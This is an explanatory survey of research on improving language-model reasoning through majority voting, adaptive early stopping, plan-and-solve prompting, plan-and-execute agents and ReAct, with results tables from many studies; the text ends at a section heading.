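If the right answer is often among those sampled, a better way of choosing could find it. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 50 olympiad-level problems from a competition, with a vote over eight attempts per problem. Over 21 runs, it solved 39.3 problems on average and 42 at best. Data from the competition's hosts show that the model solves about 45.5 of the problems at least once in 20 attempts. Some of that gap comes from having 20 attempts instead of eight, and the rest comes from right answers that lose the vote.

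Nitarach also gave the eight attempts different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, hoping to make their errors differ. The mixed prompts scored 38 to 40, within the normal variation between runs. Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a high temperature already makes the errors independent. The correlation estimates don't support this, because their formula gives −1/(N − 1) for any split vote among N attempts, whatever the model does.

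In 2023, GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own answers. When Wang, Jain and colleagues asked it whether each answer was right, it accepted 99.2% of the right answers on GSM8K but rejected only 15.6% of the wrong ones. Weighting the votes by these judgements did better than a plain vote on GSM8K and MATH but worse on three other benchmarks. In a newer comparison by Komiyama and colleagues, a plain vote over five answers to each 2025 AIME problem beat both separately trained scoring models and a language model acting as judge.

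Komiyama and colleagues also combined different models in one vote, with a weight for each model. With unlimited samples, gpt-oss-20b alone would get 90.0% on the 2025 AIME and Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would get 73.0%, but the best mixture would get 93.3%. That gain is one of the exam's 30 problems, and the researchers chose the weights on the same exam. When they chose weights on the 2024 exam instead, the mixture matched or beat its best member on the 2025 exam in 106 of 165 combinations of three models. A weaker model can therefore help if it makes different mistakes, but there is little evidence for a large gain.

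### Answers that are hard to count

Even in mathematics, the program that counts the votes has to treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, or it will split one answer's votes. For code, researchers can run the sampled programs on test cases and vote on the outputs. This kind of voting doesn't work for an essay or a long explanation, because no two samples will match.

*Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) adapts voting to long factual answers. The method splits the samples into statements, groups those that say the same thing, and builds a new answer from the statements that recur. On two sets of questions that need long answers, merging parts of several samples gave better results than picking the one sample most similar to the others. The method requires judging whether statements agree instead of only counting matching answers, and a recurring statement can still be a shared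 error.

### Many short chains or one long one

Voting can't make up for chains that are all too short for the problem. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a task about a graph, a set of points joined by lines, that consists of two separate, identical pieces. The model gets a shuffled list of the lines, a starting point s and two targets, t₁ and t₂, and has to say which target is in the same piece as s. Guessing is right 50% of the time.

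They first prove that one chain of length polynomial in the graph's size can solve the task, but a vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does no better than guessing. The proof assumes a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory. Like the ceiling theorems of He and colleagues, it treats the whole procedure as one shallow circuit.

To study chains of intermediate length, they use a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of one point. Suppose each piece is a path of 100 lines and s is at one end of its path. A chain with 99 lookups can always find the right target. With 49 or fewer, its chance of doing so is exactly 50%, and voting over a million such chains does not improve it.

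Their other graph is harder. It has d sections in a row, each with a short route of l lines and a long route of 2l. The two routes can't be told apart without following one, so a chain needs about 1.5l steps per section on average. A chain slightly longer than 2ld steps almost always succeeds. One noticeably shorter than 1.5ld has to happen to take the short route at most of the junctions to finish, and its advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows. If each chain is right 51% of the time, a vote needs about 460 chains to be right two thirds of the time. At 50.1%, it needs about 46,000. The number of short chains needed to replace one long chain therefore grows exponentially with d.

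The researchers acknowledge that no theory directly supports the lookup model, so they also ran experiments. Small transformers trained to explore the graph and backtrack solved the version with five sections perfectly. Those trained to write only the shortest path scored 0%, because they couldn't identify the right branch or recover from a wrong turn. Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing. Below that length, extra votes barely helped. Once the chains were long enough, adding votes was more efficient than lengthening them further, which brought smaller and smaller gains.

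Nitarach's competition runs show a similar trade-off under a fixed time limit of five hours. Going from eight to 32 attempts with the smaller gpt-oss-20b left less time for each attempt. The accuracy of a single attempt fell from 61% to 52%, and the score fell from an average of 31 problems to 26. The three runs with eight attempts scored between 28 and 35, so some of the drop in score may be noise.

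### Stopping once the vote is settled

If the first four of 40 chains agree, the other 36 are unlikely to change the result. In 2023, Aggarwal and colleagues proposed a rule for stopping early, which *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) and later papers build on. Let v₁ be the votes for the leading answer and v₂ the votes for the runner-up. If every split between the two is equally likely before sampling, the leader's true share follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling stops once the probability that this share exceeds one half reaches a threshold, such as 95%.

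Sampling stops once the estimated probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one reaches 95%. Three votes to none give 93.75%, so sampling continues, and four to none give 96.9%, so it stops. If a rival has one vote, the leader needs six. The 95% threshold doesn't guarantee that the leader is the model's most common answer, and it doesn't measure whether that answer is correct.

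Komiyama and colleagues tested a related rule on MATH-500 with gpt-oss-20b. With an average of three samples per problem, it matched the accuracy of a fixed ten samples, and with an average of about ten, it matched a fixed hundred. Token use fell proportionally less than the number of samples, because problems where the vote settles early also tend to have short answers.

Other rules also use the model's confidence. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average number of calls from 16 to 6.7 on five benchmarks and stayed within 0.4 points of the full vote. *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports preserving accuracy on GSM8K with about 70% less computation than standard voting, using Google's Gemma-3-4B. Yang, Li and colleagues used signals in the greedy answer to decide whether to vote at all. This removed 36%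 to 79% of the computation and kept about 98% of the accuracy, but the uncertainty is wide enough that the loss could be 14% or more.

Voting needs more samples when the top two answers are close in probability. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Self-Consistency*, show that the number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between those two probabilities, so halving the gap takes four times as many. For answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, their formula gives roughly 420 samples to identify the most likely answer with 95% confidence.

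They reduce this by using more information from each chain. At the end of a chain, the model has a probability for every option, such as 26% for A, 43% for B, 21% for C and 10% for D. Ordinary voting draws one letter and discards the probabilities. Using all four can cut the growth to as little as 1/Δ when the probabilities agree across chains. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, the method needed 46% to 96% fewer chains than rules that use only the answers.

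This is consistent with the 2022 finding that weighting by probability added nothing. Wang, Wei and colleagues used the probability of the whole chain, which mostly reflects how predictable its wording is, while Huang and colleagues used the probabilities of the answers after the reasoning is complete. Their method needs a known list of possible answers and access to the model's probabilities, which some providers don't offer.

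These rules all reduce the number of chains, but each chain still has to run to its end. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) describes a complementary approach that saves tokens within chains by voting early and dropping some before they finish.

### When the provider counts the votes

A company that runs the vote on its own servers and charges for every chain has a reason to generate more chains than it needs. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that a public stopping rule isn't enough to prevent this, even if the customer checks that sampling stopped when it should have. A dishonest provider can bill for extra chains and still show the customer a record that fits the rule.

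They simulated this with the 95% rule described above. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the median question allowed no extra chains, but the average was 13.5. On AIME problems, the median was 5 and the average 101, because a few questions with close votes allowed hundreds or thousands. Even the most powerful statistical test of a single record, set to accuse an honest provider at most 10% of the time, left plenty of room to overcharge. Combining evidence from many questions would make repeated overcharging harder to hide. The problem doesn't arise when the customer's own program requests the chains one at a time and decides when to stop.

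## What does planning before solving add?

Voting corrects mistakes that vary from one sample to the next, but it can't correct a mistake the model makes most of the time. Plan-and-solve prompting is meant to prevent some mistakes. In 2023 it beat "Let's think step by step" by a few percentage points. With newer models, the difference is close to zero.

### Three kinds of error

Wang, Xu and colleagues gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a sample of 100 GSM8K problems with the prompt "Let's think step by step". The model got 46 wrong, and the researchers assigned each error to one of three causes. The examples in the table are made up and use Mrs. Lim's milk problem, whose answer is $616.

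| Error | Wrong answers out of 100 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 7 | Working out 176 × 3.50 as 606 |
| Missing step | 12 | Leaving out this morning's milk, which gives $441 |
| Misreading | 27 | Subtracting the 18 gallons from yesterday evening's milk instead of yesterday morning's, which gives $665 |

### What the prompts ask for

To reduce missing steps, plan-and-solve prompting asks the model for a plan that lists the operations before it does any arithmetic. The model can then refer to the plan as it writes the solution, so it should be less likely to skip an operation. The plan contains no intermediate results, so the model still has to do all the calculation afterwards.

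The longer version, PS+, also tells the model to "extract relevant variables and their corresponding numerals", because the researchers expected that a model that overlooks a number would skip the step that uses it. The instruction to calculate intermediate values is also meant to prevent missing steps, and a reminder to pay attention to correct calculation and common sense is meant to prevent arithmetic slips. Apart from the opening request to understand the problem, neither prompt addresses misreading.

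Models don't always comply. When the researchers checked 100 plan-and-solve responses, 90 contained a plan.

### The results in 2023

The table compares four prompts on six sets of maths problems, all with text-davinci-003. The last column gives results for the few-shot prompt, which has eight worked examples (four for AQuA).

| Dataset | Step by step | Plan-and-solve | PS+ | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
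| MultiArith | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| GSM8K | 56.4% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 58.4% |
| AddSub | 85.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| AQuA | 38.9% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| SingleEq | 88.1% | 89.2% | 94.7% | 93.5% |
| SVAMP | 69.9% | 72.0% | 75.7% | 80.3% |
| Average | 70.4% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 77.6% |

On average, PS+ came within a percentage point of prompting with worked examples, without anyone having to write examples. It also beat the 73.5% average of a method in which the model writes a Python program that is then run.

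The gain on GSM8K was only 2.9 percentage points, or about 38 of its 1,319 problems. The researchers suggest that GSM8K's problems have harder wording than those in the other sets. That explanation fits their error counts, since harder wording should produce more misreadings.

With voting over ten samples per problem, PS+ still beat "Let's think step by step", scoring 73.7% against 70.7% on GSM8K and 84.4% against 81.7% on SVAMP. Voting added 14 to 15 points on GSM8K with either prompt, about five times as much as PS+ did, but it took ten times as many responses.

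### How much of the gain comes from the plan?

Wang and colleagues also tested the instructions in different combinations. On GSM8K, asking the model to list the variables and then solve the problem step by step scored 50.5%, about 6 points worse than "Let's think step by step" alone. Adding an instruction to calculate intermediate values raised this to 54.8%. The plan instruction alone scored 58.2%, and all the instructions together scored 59.3%. The researchers conclude that listing variables doesn't help without a plan.

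Averaged over all six datasets, the request for a plan accounts for less than half of PS+'s gain over "Let's think step by step". Plan-and-solve gained 2.5 points, and the extra instructions in PS+ added another 3.8. PS+ also gained 6.9 points on AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems that need little planning.

Some of the gain may come from choosing the best-scoring wording. For GSM8K and AQuA, the PS+ score in the table is the best of several versions the researchers tried on the same questions. On AQuA, a version that asked the model to "make a complete plan" scored 46.0%, while a nearly identical one that asked it to "devise a plan" scored 42.9%, barely above plain plan-and-solve. AQuA has 254 questions, so the difference is eight questions. The researchers say that GPT-3 models are sensitive to wording.

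### Errors a plan can't repair

The researchers repeated the error analysis with both new prompts.

| Prompt | Calculation | Missing step | Misreading | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 7 | 12 | 27 | 46 |
| Plan-and-solve | 7 | 10 | 26 | 43 |
| PS+ | 5 | 7 | 27 | 39 |

PS+ removed 7 of the 19 calculation and missing-step errors, the kinds you would expect it to reduce, and none of the misreadings. Even a prompt that removed all 19 would have left the model with 27 wrong answers. The changes are small enough for chance to explain some of them.

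A plan can't fix a misreading because the model writes the plan from the same reading of the problem. If that reading takes the 18 gallons off the evening's milk, the plan will include subtracting 18 from 82. The model can follow the plan perfectly and still get $665.

Competition problems show a related failure. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, describe a problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

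12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

A solver that planned first chose to use the discriminant (the part of the quadratic formula under the square root) and counted 84 solution pairs. The correct count is 117. The left side of the equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two straight lines, which contain 67 and 51 pairs and share the point (0, 0). The solver had made its plan without noticing that the equation factors.

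Wang and Zhang used a language model to judge why models trained to plan first got MATH-500 problems wrong. The judge model attributed a large share of the errors to not understanding what the problem required, and a second judge model gave similar results.

They also trained models to write an analysis of the problem before the plan, then replaced that analysis with other text. Qwen3-4B scored 97.2% on MATH-500 with its own analysis, 94.2% with a generic placeholder, and 46.8% with the analysis of a different problem. Compared with the placeholder, the model's own analysis added 3 points, while the wrong one lowered the score by 47. A model would rarely write an analysis that far off, but the experiment shows how closely it follows the analysis that comes before its plan.

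Prompts that target misreadings directly can reduce them. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving >97% on GSM8K*, asked the model to pick out the core question, then list the information needed to answer it, then solve the problem. They sorted GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors on 300 GSM8K problems by hand. Compared with "Let's think step by step", their method reduced misreadings from 64 to 39, missing steps from 12 to 3 and calculation errors from 6 to 2. Accuracy on the full test rose from 78.9% to 82.3%, while PS+ reached 79.3%. The method uses three calls to the model, but a single-prompt version did about as well.

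### Plan prompts on newer models

The same error counts help explain why plan prompts now add so little. Calculation errors and missing steps affected 19% of the problems with text-davinci-003, but only 6% (18 of 300) with GPT-3.5-Turbo. The newer model rarely skipped a step, so a plan could prevent few errors.

Three other studies tested plan prompts on models without built-in reasoning or with it switched off:

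- Yin and Carenini (2025), in *Improving Language Models with Intentional Analysis*, used five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and code.
- Wang and Zhang used a longer prompt that asked for an analysis of the problem and then a plan, with a vote over 16 samples.
- Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, used puzzles such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning hospital beds. Their plan prompt first asked for a sketch of 4 to 10 subgoals and then, in a separate call, for the full list of actions.

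| Model | Test | Step by step | Plan prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Six maths sets | 80.9% | 81.2% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | Six maths sets | 90.6% | 91.4% | Zhong and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Two commonsense sets | 69.2% | 65.8% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | Five mixed benchmarks | 60.4% | 60.1% | Yin and Carenini |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 80.6% | 80.4% | Wang and Zhang |
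| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 58.0% | Wang and Zhang |
| GPT-4o | 40 puzzles | 77.5% | 75.0% | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40 puzzles | 62.5% | 65.0% | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40 puzzles | 27.5% | 17.5% | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 40 puzzles | 22.5% | 22.5% | Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues |

Some of the differences are gains and others are losses, and no gain reaches 3 points. The commonsense result is the opposite of the one from 2023, when PS+ raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on the same two datasets by 6.7 and 1.6 points.

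The puzzles ought to suit a planning prompt best. A program checked each plan and counted it as correct only if every action was possible when its turn came and the last one reached the goal. The plan prompt raised GPT-4o from 57.5% to 75.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 45.0% to 65.0% over a plain request for the solution. Chain-of-thought prompting gained about as much, but it used roughly three times as many tokens as the plain request, while the plan prompt used twice as many. With only 40 puzzles, a difference had to reach 25 points to pass the study's correction for multiple comparisons, and none did.

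Under every prompting strategy, roughly half or more of the solutions contained an action that was impossible at that point, such as picking up a block with another one on top of it. These solutions made up 89% of the failures. A sketch of subgoals doesn't help the model keep track of which actions are possible after each move.

Asking for a plan first seems to change little for reasoning models. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that plan-and-solve made no noticeable difference to accuracy or output length with Qwen3's reasoning mode on.

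### Agents that plan first

Plan-and-solve is a single prompt, whereas plan-and-execute agents call a model many times and use tools. Researchers don't always distinguish the two. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) compares its method with what it calls the "standard" plan-and-solve pipeline, in which one trained version of a model writes the plan and another carries it out. The weaknesses it reports were observed in that pipeline, not in the single prompt. The plans tended to assume that every step would succeed, early errors carried over into later steps, and the second model sometimes drifted from the plan.

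The usual alternative for agents is a ReAct loop, which keeps the whole history in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes plan-and-execute as a way to avoid that growing history, because a separate ReAct-style loop handles each subtask and may see only the plan and summaries of earlier work. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), planning once can also be cheaper than reasoning at every step, and independent steps can run in parallel. But a failed early step can make the rest of the plan useless.

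*When Do Tools and Planning Help Large Language Models Think?* (Ghoshal and Al-Bustami, 2026) compared a plan-and-execute agent with a single call to the same model. One task was Event-QA, a set of questions about events with short answers such as a count, a name, or yes or no. The agent could look up entities in DBpedia, a large database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, explore the database's structure, and write queries for it. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 47.5% with a single call to 67.5% with the agent, but the average time per question rose from about 8 seconds to about 317. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did best with a simpler agent that only searched Wikipedia, which raised its accuracy from 35% to 55% and took about 84 seconds per question.

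These figures come from 40 questions, so GPT-4o's gain amounts to eight more correct answers. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −1 to 41 points for the gain. The researchers had also tuned the agent on 20 of the 40 questions. GPT-4o without planning had scored 65% on an earlier batch of 20, so the choice of questions affects the score about as much as the agent does.

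The comparison also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the tools, because the single call had neither. Some of the questions may need only a fact that the model doesn't know. To measure what planning adds, the researchers would have needed an agent with the same tools and no plan.

Planning did worse on the other task, in which the models wrote persuasive replies to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The agent could search the web for background.

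| Model | One call | Plan and web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70%, about 6 seconds | 40%, 21 to 27 seconds |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75%, about 6 seconds | 50%, 150 to 216 seconds |

This result shows that the agent's replies shared fewer words with the human ones, but not that they were less persuasive. A reply counted as correct if its word overlap with at least one human Reddit reply reached 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a persuasive argument in different words could fail. The agent's instructions also asked for a succinct reply that named its sources, which probably made its wording less like a typical Reddit comment. Ghoshal and Al-Bustami recommend adding measures that compare meaning.

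A larger test with newer models shows a different problem with planning ahead. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that required a series of tool calls and recorded whether each call was valid. A call is invalid if, for example, it uses an identifier that no earlier step has retrieved. When GPT-5.4 followed an unchecked plan, it completed 94% of the tasks on one benchmark, but only 47% of its runs were free of invalid calls. So in at least 47% of the runs, the agent made an invalid call but still completed the task.

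Recovering from an invalid call may be easy in a test, but such errors matter more when the calls move money or change records. Rezaeian and colleagues therefore added a second model call to check the plan before the agent started. It looked for missing tools, wrong arguments and unmet conditions, and sent the plan back for revision if it found any. With this check, 94% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid calls, and the agent still completed about as many tasks.

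## What does ReAct gain by acting between thoughts?

A ReAct agent chooses each step after reading the result of the previous one, whereas an agent that plans first has to choose its steps before it has seen any results. ReAct can also look up facts that the model doesn't know. In the original experiments, acting between thoughts helped with checking claims against Wikipedia, did not help on its own with questions that combine several facts, and helped most in simulated household tasks. Later researchers have disputed the household result.

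### Thoughts as actions that change only the context

Yao and colleagues describe ReAct as a small change to the usual formal picture of an agent. At step t, the agent has a context, which is everything that has happened so far:

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Each o is an observation, such as the question or some text from a web page, and each a is an action. The agent picks its next action from a set A according to a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives each action a probability in the context c_t. In ReAct, the policy is a language model with a few demonstrations in its prompt.

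ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. An action from A affects the environment and brings back an observation:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

A piece of text from L is a thought. It brings back no observation, so the context only grows by the thought itself:

c_{t+1} = (c_t, a_t)

ReAct becomes an ordinary chain of thought if you remove every action in A except the one that gives the answer, because the model can then only write thoughts before answering. Removing L instead leaves an agent that acts without written reasoning, which Yao and colleagues call Act.

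For questions about facts, A consists of three actions: search[entity] searches Wikipedia, lookup[string] looks up a phrase, and finish[answer] gives the answer. If no page has the entity's name, the search returns up to five similar titles. This tool is deliberately weaker than modern search systems, so that the model has to work out what to look for.

One of the hand-written demonstrations for HotpotQA uses all three actions. Its question mentions a song about Milhouse, a character in *The Simpsons*, and asks who the show's creator named him after.

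| Step | What the model writes | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Thought | The song is irrelevant, so only Milhouse's page is needed | Nothing |
| Action | search[Milhouse] | The page's opening, which describes the character but not his name |
| Thought | The opening doesn't give the answer, so try the phrase "named after" | Nothing |
| Action | lookup[named after] | A sentence naming Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous |
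| Thought | The answer is Richard Nixon | Nothing |
| Action | finish[Richard Nixon] | The task ends |

PaLM followed the same pattern on new questions. One asked which president appointed an admiral, identified only as a co-author of the writer David Chanoff, as ambassador to Britain. The model searched for Chanoff, then for William J. Crowe, and answered Bill Clinton. It couldn't have written the second query in advance unless it already knew the admiral's name.

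### Facts that reasoning can't supply

Without a tool, a model can get facts only from its prompt and its weights. A longer chain of thought can draw new conclusions from those facts, and it may help the model recall one. If a fact is in neither the prompt nor the weights, and doesn't follow from what is there, the model can only guess it, and voting over many chains only picks the most common guess.

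Yao and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about the size of a hotel that had grown since the question was written. The ordinary prompt and the chain-of-thought prompt both gave invented answers. Act could search but also failed, because it had no written reasoning to guide the search. ReAct found the current figure, which differed from the benchmark's outdated answer.

### The results on PaLM

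The main experiments used PaLM-540B, with six demonstrations for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. The competing prompts used the same demonstrations with parts removed. The Act prompt omitted the thoughts, the chain-of-thought prompt omitted the actions and observations, and the standard prompt kept only the question and answer. HotpotQA answers were counted as correct only if they matched the reference exactly.

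| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Act | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then voting | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Voting first, then ReAct | 34.2% | 64.6% |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored 2 points below chain of thought and slightly below the standard prompt, even though it was the only one of the three with access to Wikipedia. The gap is small. With the same model, ReAct scored 29.4% on a random sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, so the choice of questions can change the score as much as the choice of method.

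On FEVER, ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. Many false claims there differ from the truth in one detail, and a model working from memory tends to accept them. One claim was that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. Using chain of thought, the model stated that the film came out in 2010 and accepted the claim. Using ReAct, it looked up the film, found that it came out in 2007 and rejected the claim. But a vote over 21 chains of thought, without any tool, scored within half a point of ReAct.

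Adding thoughts to Act raised its score by about 2 points on both benchmarks. All of the prompts scored far below systems trained for these tasks, probably partly because the search tool was weak.

### How each method fails

To find out why access to Wikipedia didn't help on HotpotQA, the researchers read 200 responses, 50 right and 50 wrong from each method.

| What they found | ReAct | Chain of thought |
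|---|---|---|
| **Among right answers** | | |
| Sound reasoning and facts | 94% | 86% |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 6% | 14% |
| **Among wrong answers** | | |
| Invented reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
| Right answer in a different form from the reference | 29% | 28% |

Chain of thought failed mainly because it invented facts. For a question about when a journal from an organisation in the Bronx first appeared, it produced an unsupported date of 1916, but the reference answer was 1909. ReAct's sample contained no such failures.

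ReAct made far more reasoning errors than chain-of-thought. A common one was a loop in which the model kept repeating its thoughts and actions. The researchers suspected that greedy decoding caused the loops, and they thought the fixed order of thought, action and observation left the model less freedom to reason. In another case, the question listed nine cast members of *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. The model began searching for the cast members one by one instead of looking up the show.

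If these shares hold for the whole benchmark, ReAct's gains and losses almost exactly cancel. Out of every 100 questions, chain of thought got about 40 wrong by inventing facts. ReAct avoided those errors but got about 23 more wrong through bad reasoning and another 17 through useless searches. The match is partly luck, since there were only 50 wrong answers per method, but it explains how a method can remove the largest source of error and still not score higher.

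The last row of the table also means that both scores are too low. Counting the answers in that row as correct would raise both scores to just under 50%.

### Two rules for switching between ReAct and voting

Because the two methods fail in different ways, Yao and colleagues combined them. They tried two rules for deciding when to switch.

1. Start with ReAct. If it hasn't finished after 7 steps on HotpotQA or 5 on FEVER, vote over chains of thought instead.
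2. Start with a vote over n chains of thought. If the most common answer gets fewer than n/2 votes, use ReAct instead.

The first rule stops runs that are probably stuck. Allowing more steps didn't help, and only about 1% of the runs that ended in a correct answer needed the full number of steps. The second rule treats a leading answer with less than half the votes as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. With 21 chains, the model turns to Wikipedia when the leading answer has 10 votes or fewer.

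The first rule did best on HotpotQA, with 35.1%, and the second on FEVER, with 64.6%. Most of the HotpotQA gain came from voting, which alone raised chain of thought from 29.4% to 33.4%. Adding the tool to voting raised the score by another 1.7 points on HotpotQA and by 4.2 points on FEVER. Both combinations matched a vote over 21 chains with only three to five samples.

If the model has learned an outdated fact, the second rule won't catch it, because most of the chains will repeat it and the vote will look decisive, so the model will never check. Under the first rule, the model always consults Wikipedia first, but a wrong answer goes uncorrected if the run finishes in time.

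### Household tasks and online shopping

Yao and colleagues also tested ReAct on tasks that require acting in a simulated environment. ALFWorld is a text game set in a house, where the player types commands to move around and carry out instructions such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. The player sees what is in a place only after going there. WebShop is a simulated store with 1.18 million real products, where the agent has to find and buy an item that fits a description.

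Thoughts help the model keep track of its progress here. In one ALFWorld game, Act picked up a knife and tried to clean it at the sink without walking there. The game replied that nothing happened, and Act repeated the same round of commands until the end. In the same game, ReAct wrote that it had the knife and now needed to go to the sink, and then went there.

Each ALFWorld prompt contained two demonstrations of the same kind of task, and there were six versions of the prompt. ReAct completed 71% of the 134 games with the best version, 57% on average and 48% with the worst. Act completed 45% with its best version, and an agent trained on 100,000 expert games per task type completed 37%. On WebShop, ReAct succeeded on 40.0% of the instructions, compared with 30.1% for Act and 59.6% for human experts.

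### Do the thoughts do the work?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argue that ReAct's gains on ALFWorld come from demonstrations that closely resemble the task, not from thoughts between the actions. They changed only the demonstrations in the prompt. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the study to more models and to WebShop, and added an Act prompt for comparison.

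They tested the thoughts in several ways:

- They moved all the thoughts into one block at the start of each demonstration, like a chain of thought.
- They replaced the thoughts with a placebo, such as advice to take a deep breath and work step by step.
- They inserted actions that fail, followed by the game's reply that nothing happens.

They then tested whether the resemblance mattered. They replaced object and place names in the demonstrations with synonyms, such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle". They also replaced one or both demonstrations with ones from another of the game's six task types. The table shows the percentage of ALFWorld games completed.

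| Demonstrations | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 27.6 | 50.7 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Act (no thoughts) | 34.3 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 43.3 |
| All thoughts at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Placebo thoughts | 30.0 | 41.0 | 36.6 | 30.0 |
| Failed actions added | 43.3 | 47.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| One from another task type | 28.3 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
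| Both from another task type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

The evidence against interleaving thoughts with actions is fairly strong. All three OpenAI models did better with the thoughts collected at the start, and Claude 3 Opus did only slightly worse. Putting the thoughts first works in ALFWorld because only the player changes anything in the house, so general advice given at the start stays valid. It might not work where the next step depends on what a search returns, as in the question about the admiral.

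The evidence for dropping thoughts entirely is weaker. GPT-4 did far better without them (70% against 27%), the opposite of what Yao and colleagues found with PaLM. But for the other three models, the difference between ReAct and Act is small enough to be chance. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were tested on only 60 games each, so a score near 50% could be off by about 13 points either way. The placebo made little difference to two of the OpenAI models, but it cut Claude 3 Opus's score from 56.6% to 30%, so the content of the thoughts seems to affect that model's performance.

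The collapse in the last row is the critics' most important result, and it holds for every model. They conclude that the models are copying from the demonstrations by a kind of approximate lookup instead of reasoning about the task. Part of the collapse may have a simpler cause. The game accepts only exact commands, and for heating tasks both demonstrations came from the task type that only puts an object somewhere, so the prompt never showed the command for heating.

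That can't explain everything. GPT-3.5 Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when the demonstrations showed how to put away one object and the task was to put away two, even though the model had seen every command it needed. With demonstrations of heating food, which include putting it in a microwave, success on the simpler task of putting an object somewhere fell from 18% to 0%. Verma and colleagues have a good case that these models needed demonstrations very close to the task.

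But prompts without interleaved thoughts have the same weakness. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both demonstrations came from another task type. The resemblance between demonstrations and task also can't explain why ReAct beat Act on PaLM, because Yao and colleagues made Act's demonstrations by removing only the thoughts from ReAct's. The newer results suggest instead that the advantage of thoughts depends on the model.

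Some scores also reflect formatting. GPT-4o completed no games with any prompt, including Act, because it added explanations to its commands and the game rejected them. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write a more forgiving parser, so that every model faced the same conditions. The game also rejected the commands that followed 40% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's thoughts and 80% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

The WebShop comparison can't show which prompt is better, because all the scores are too close to zero. No model completed more than about 8% of the tasks with any prompt, whereas Yao and colleagues reported 40% for PaLM. The critics didn't have the original instructions, so they drew their own sample, which they suggest resembled the demonstration less.

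Neither version of the critique covers HotpotQA or FEVER, so it doesn't settle how much written thoughts help a model search for facts. It also doesn't affect the argument that a model needs an outside source for facts it lacks.

### The ReAct format with little or nothing to look up

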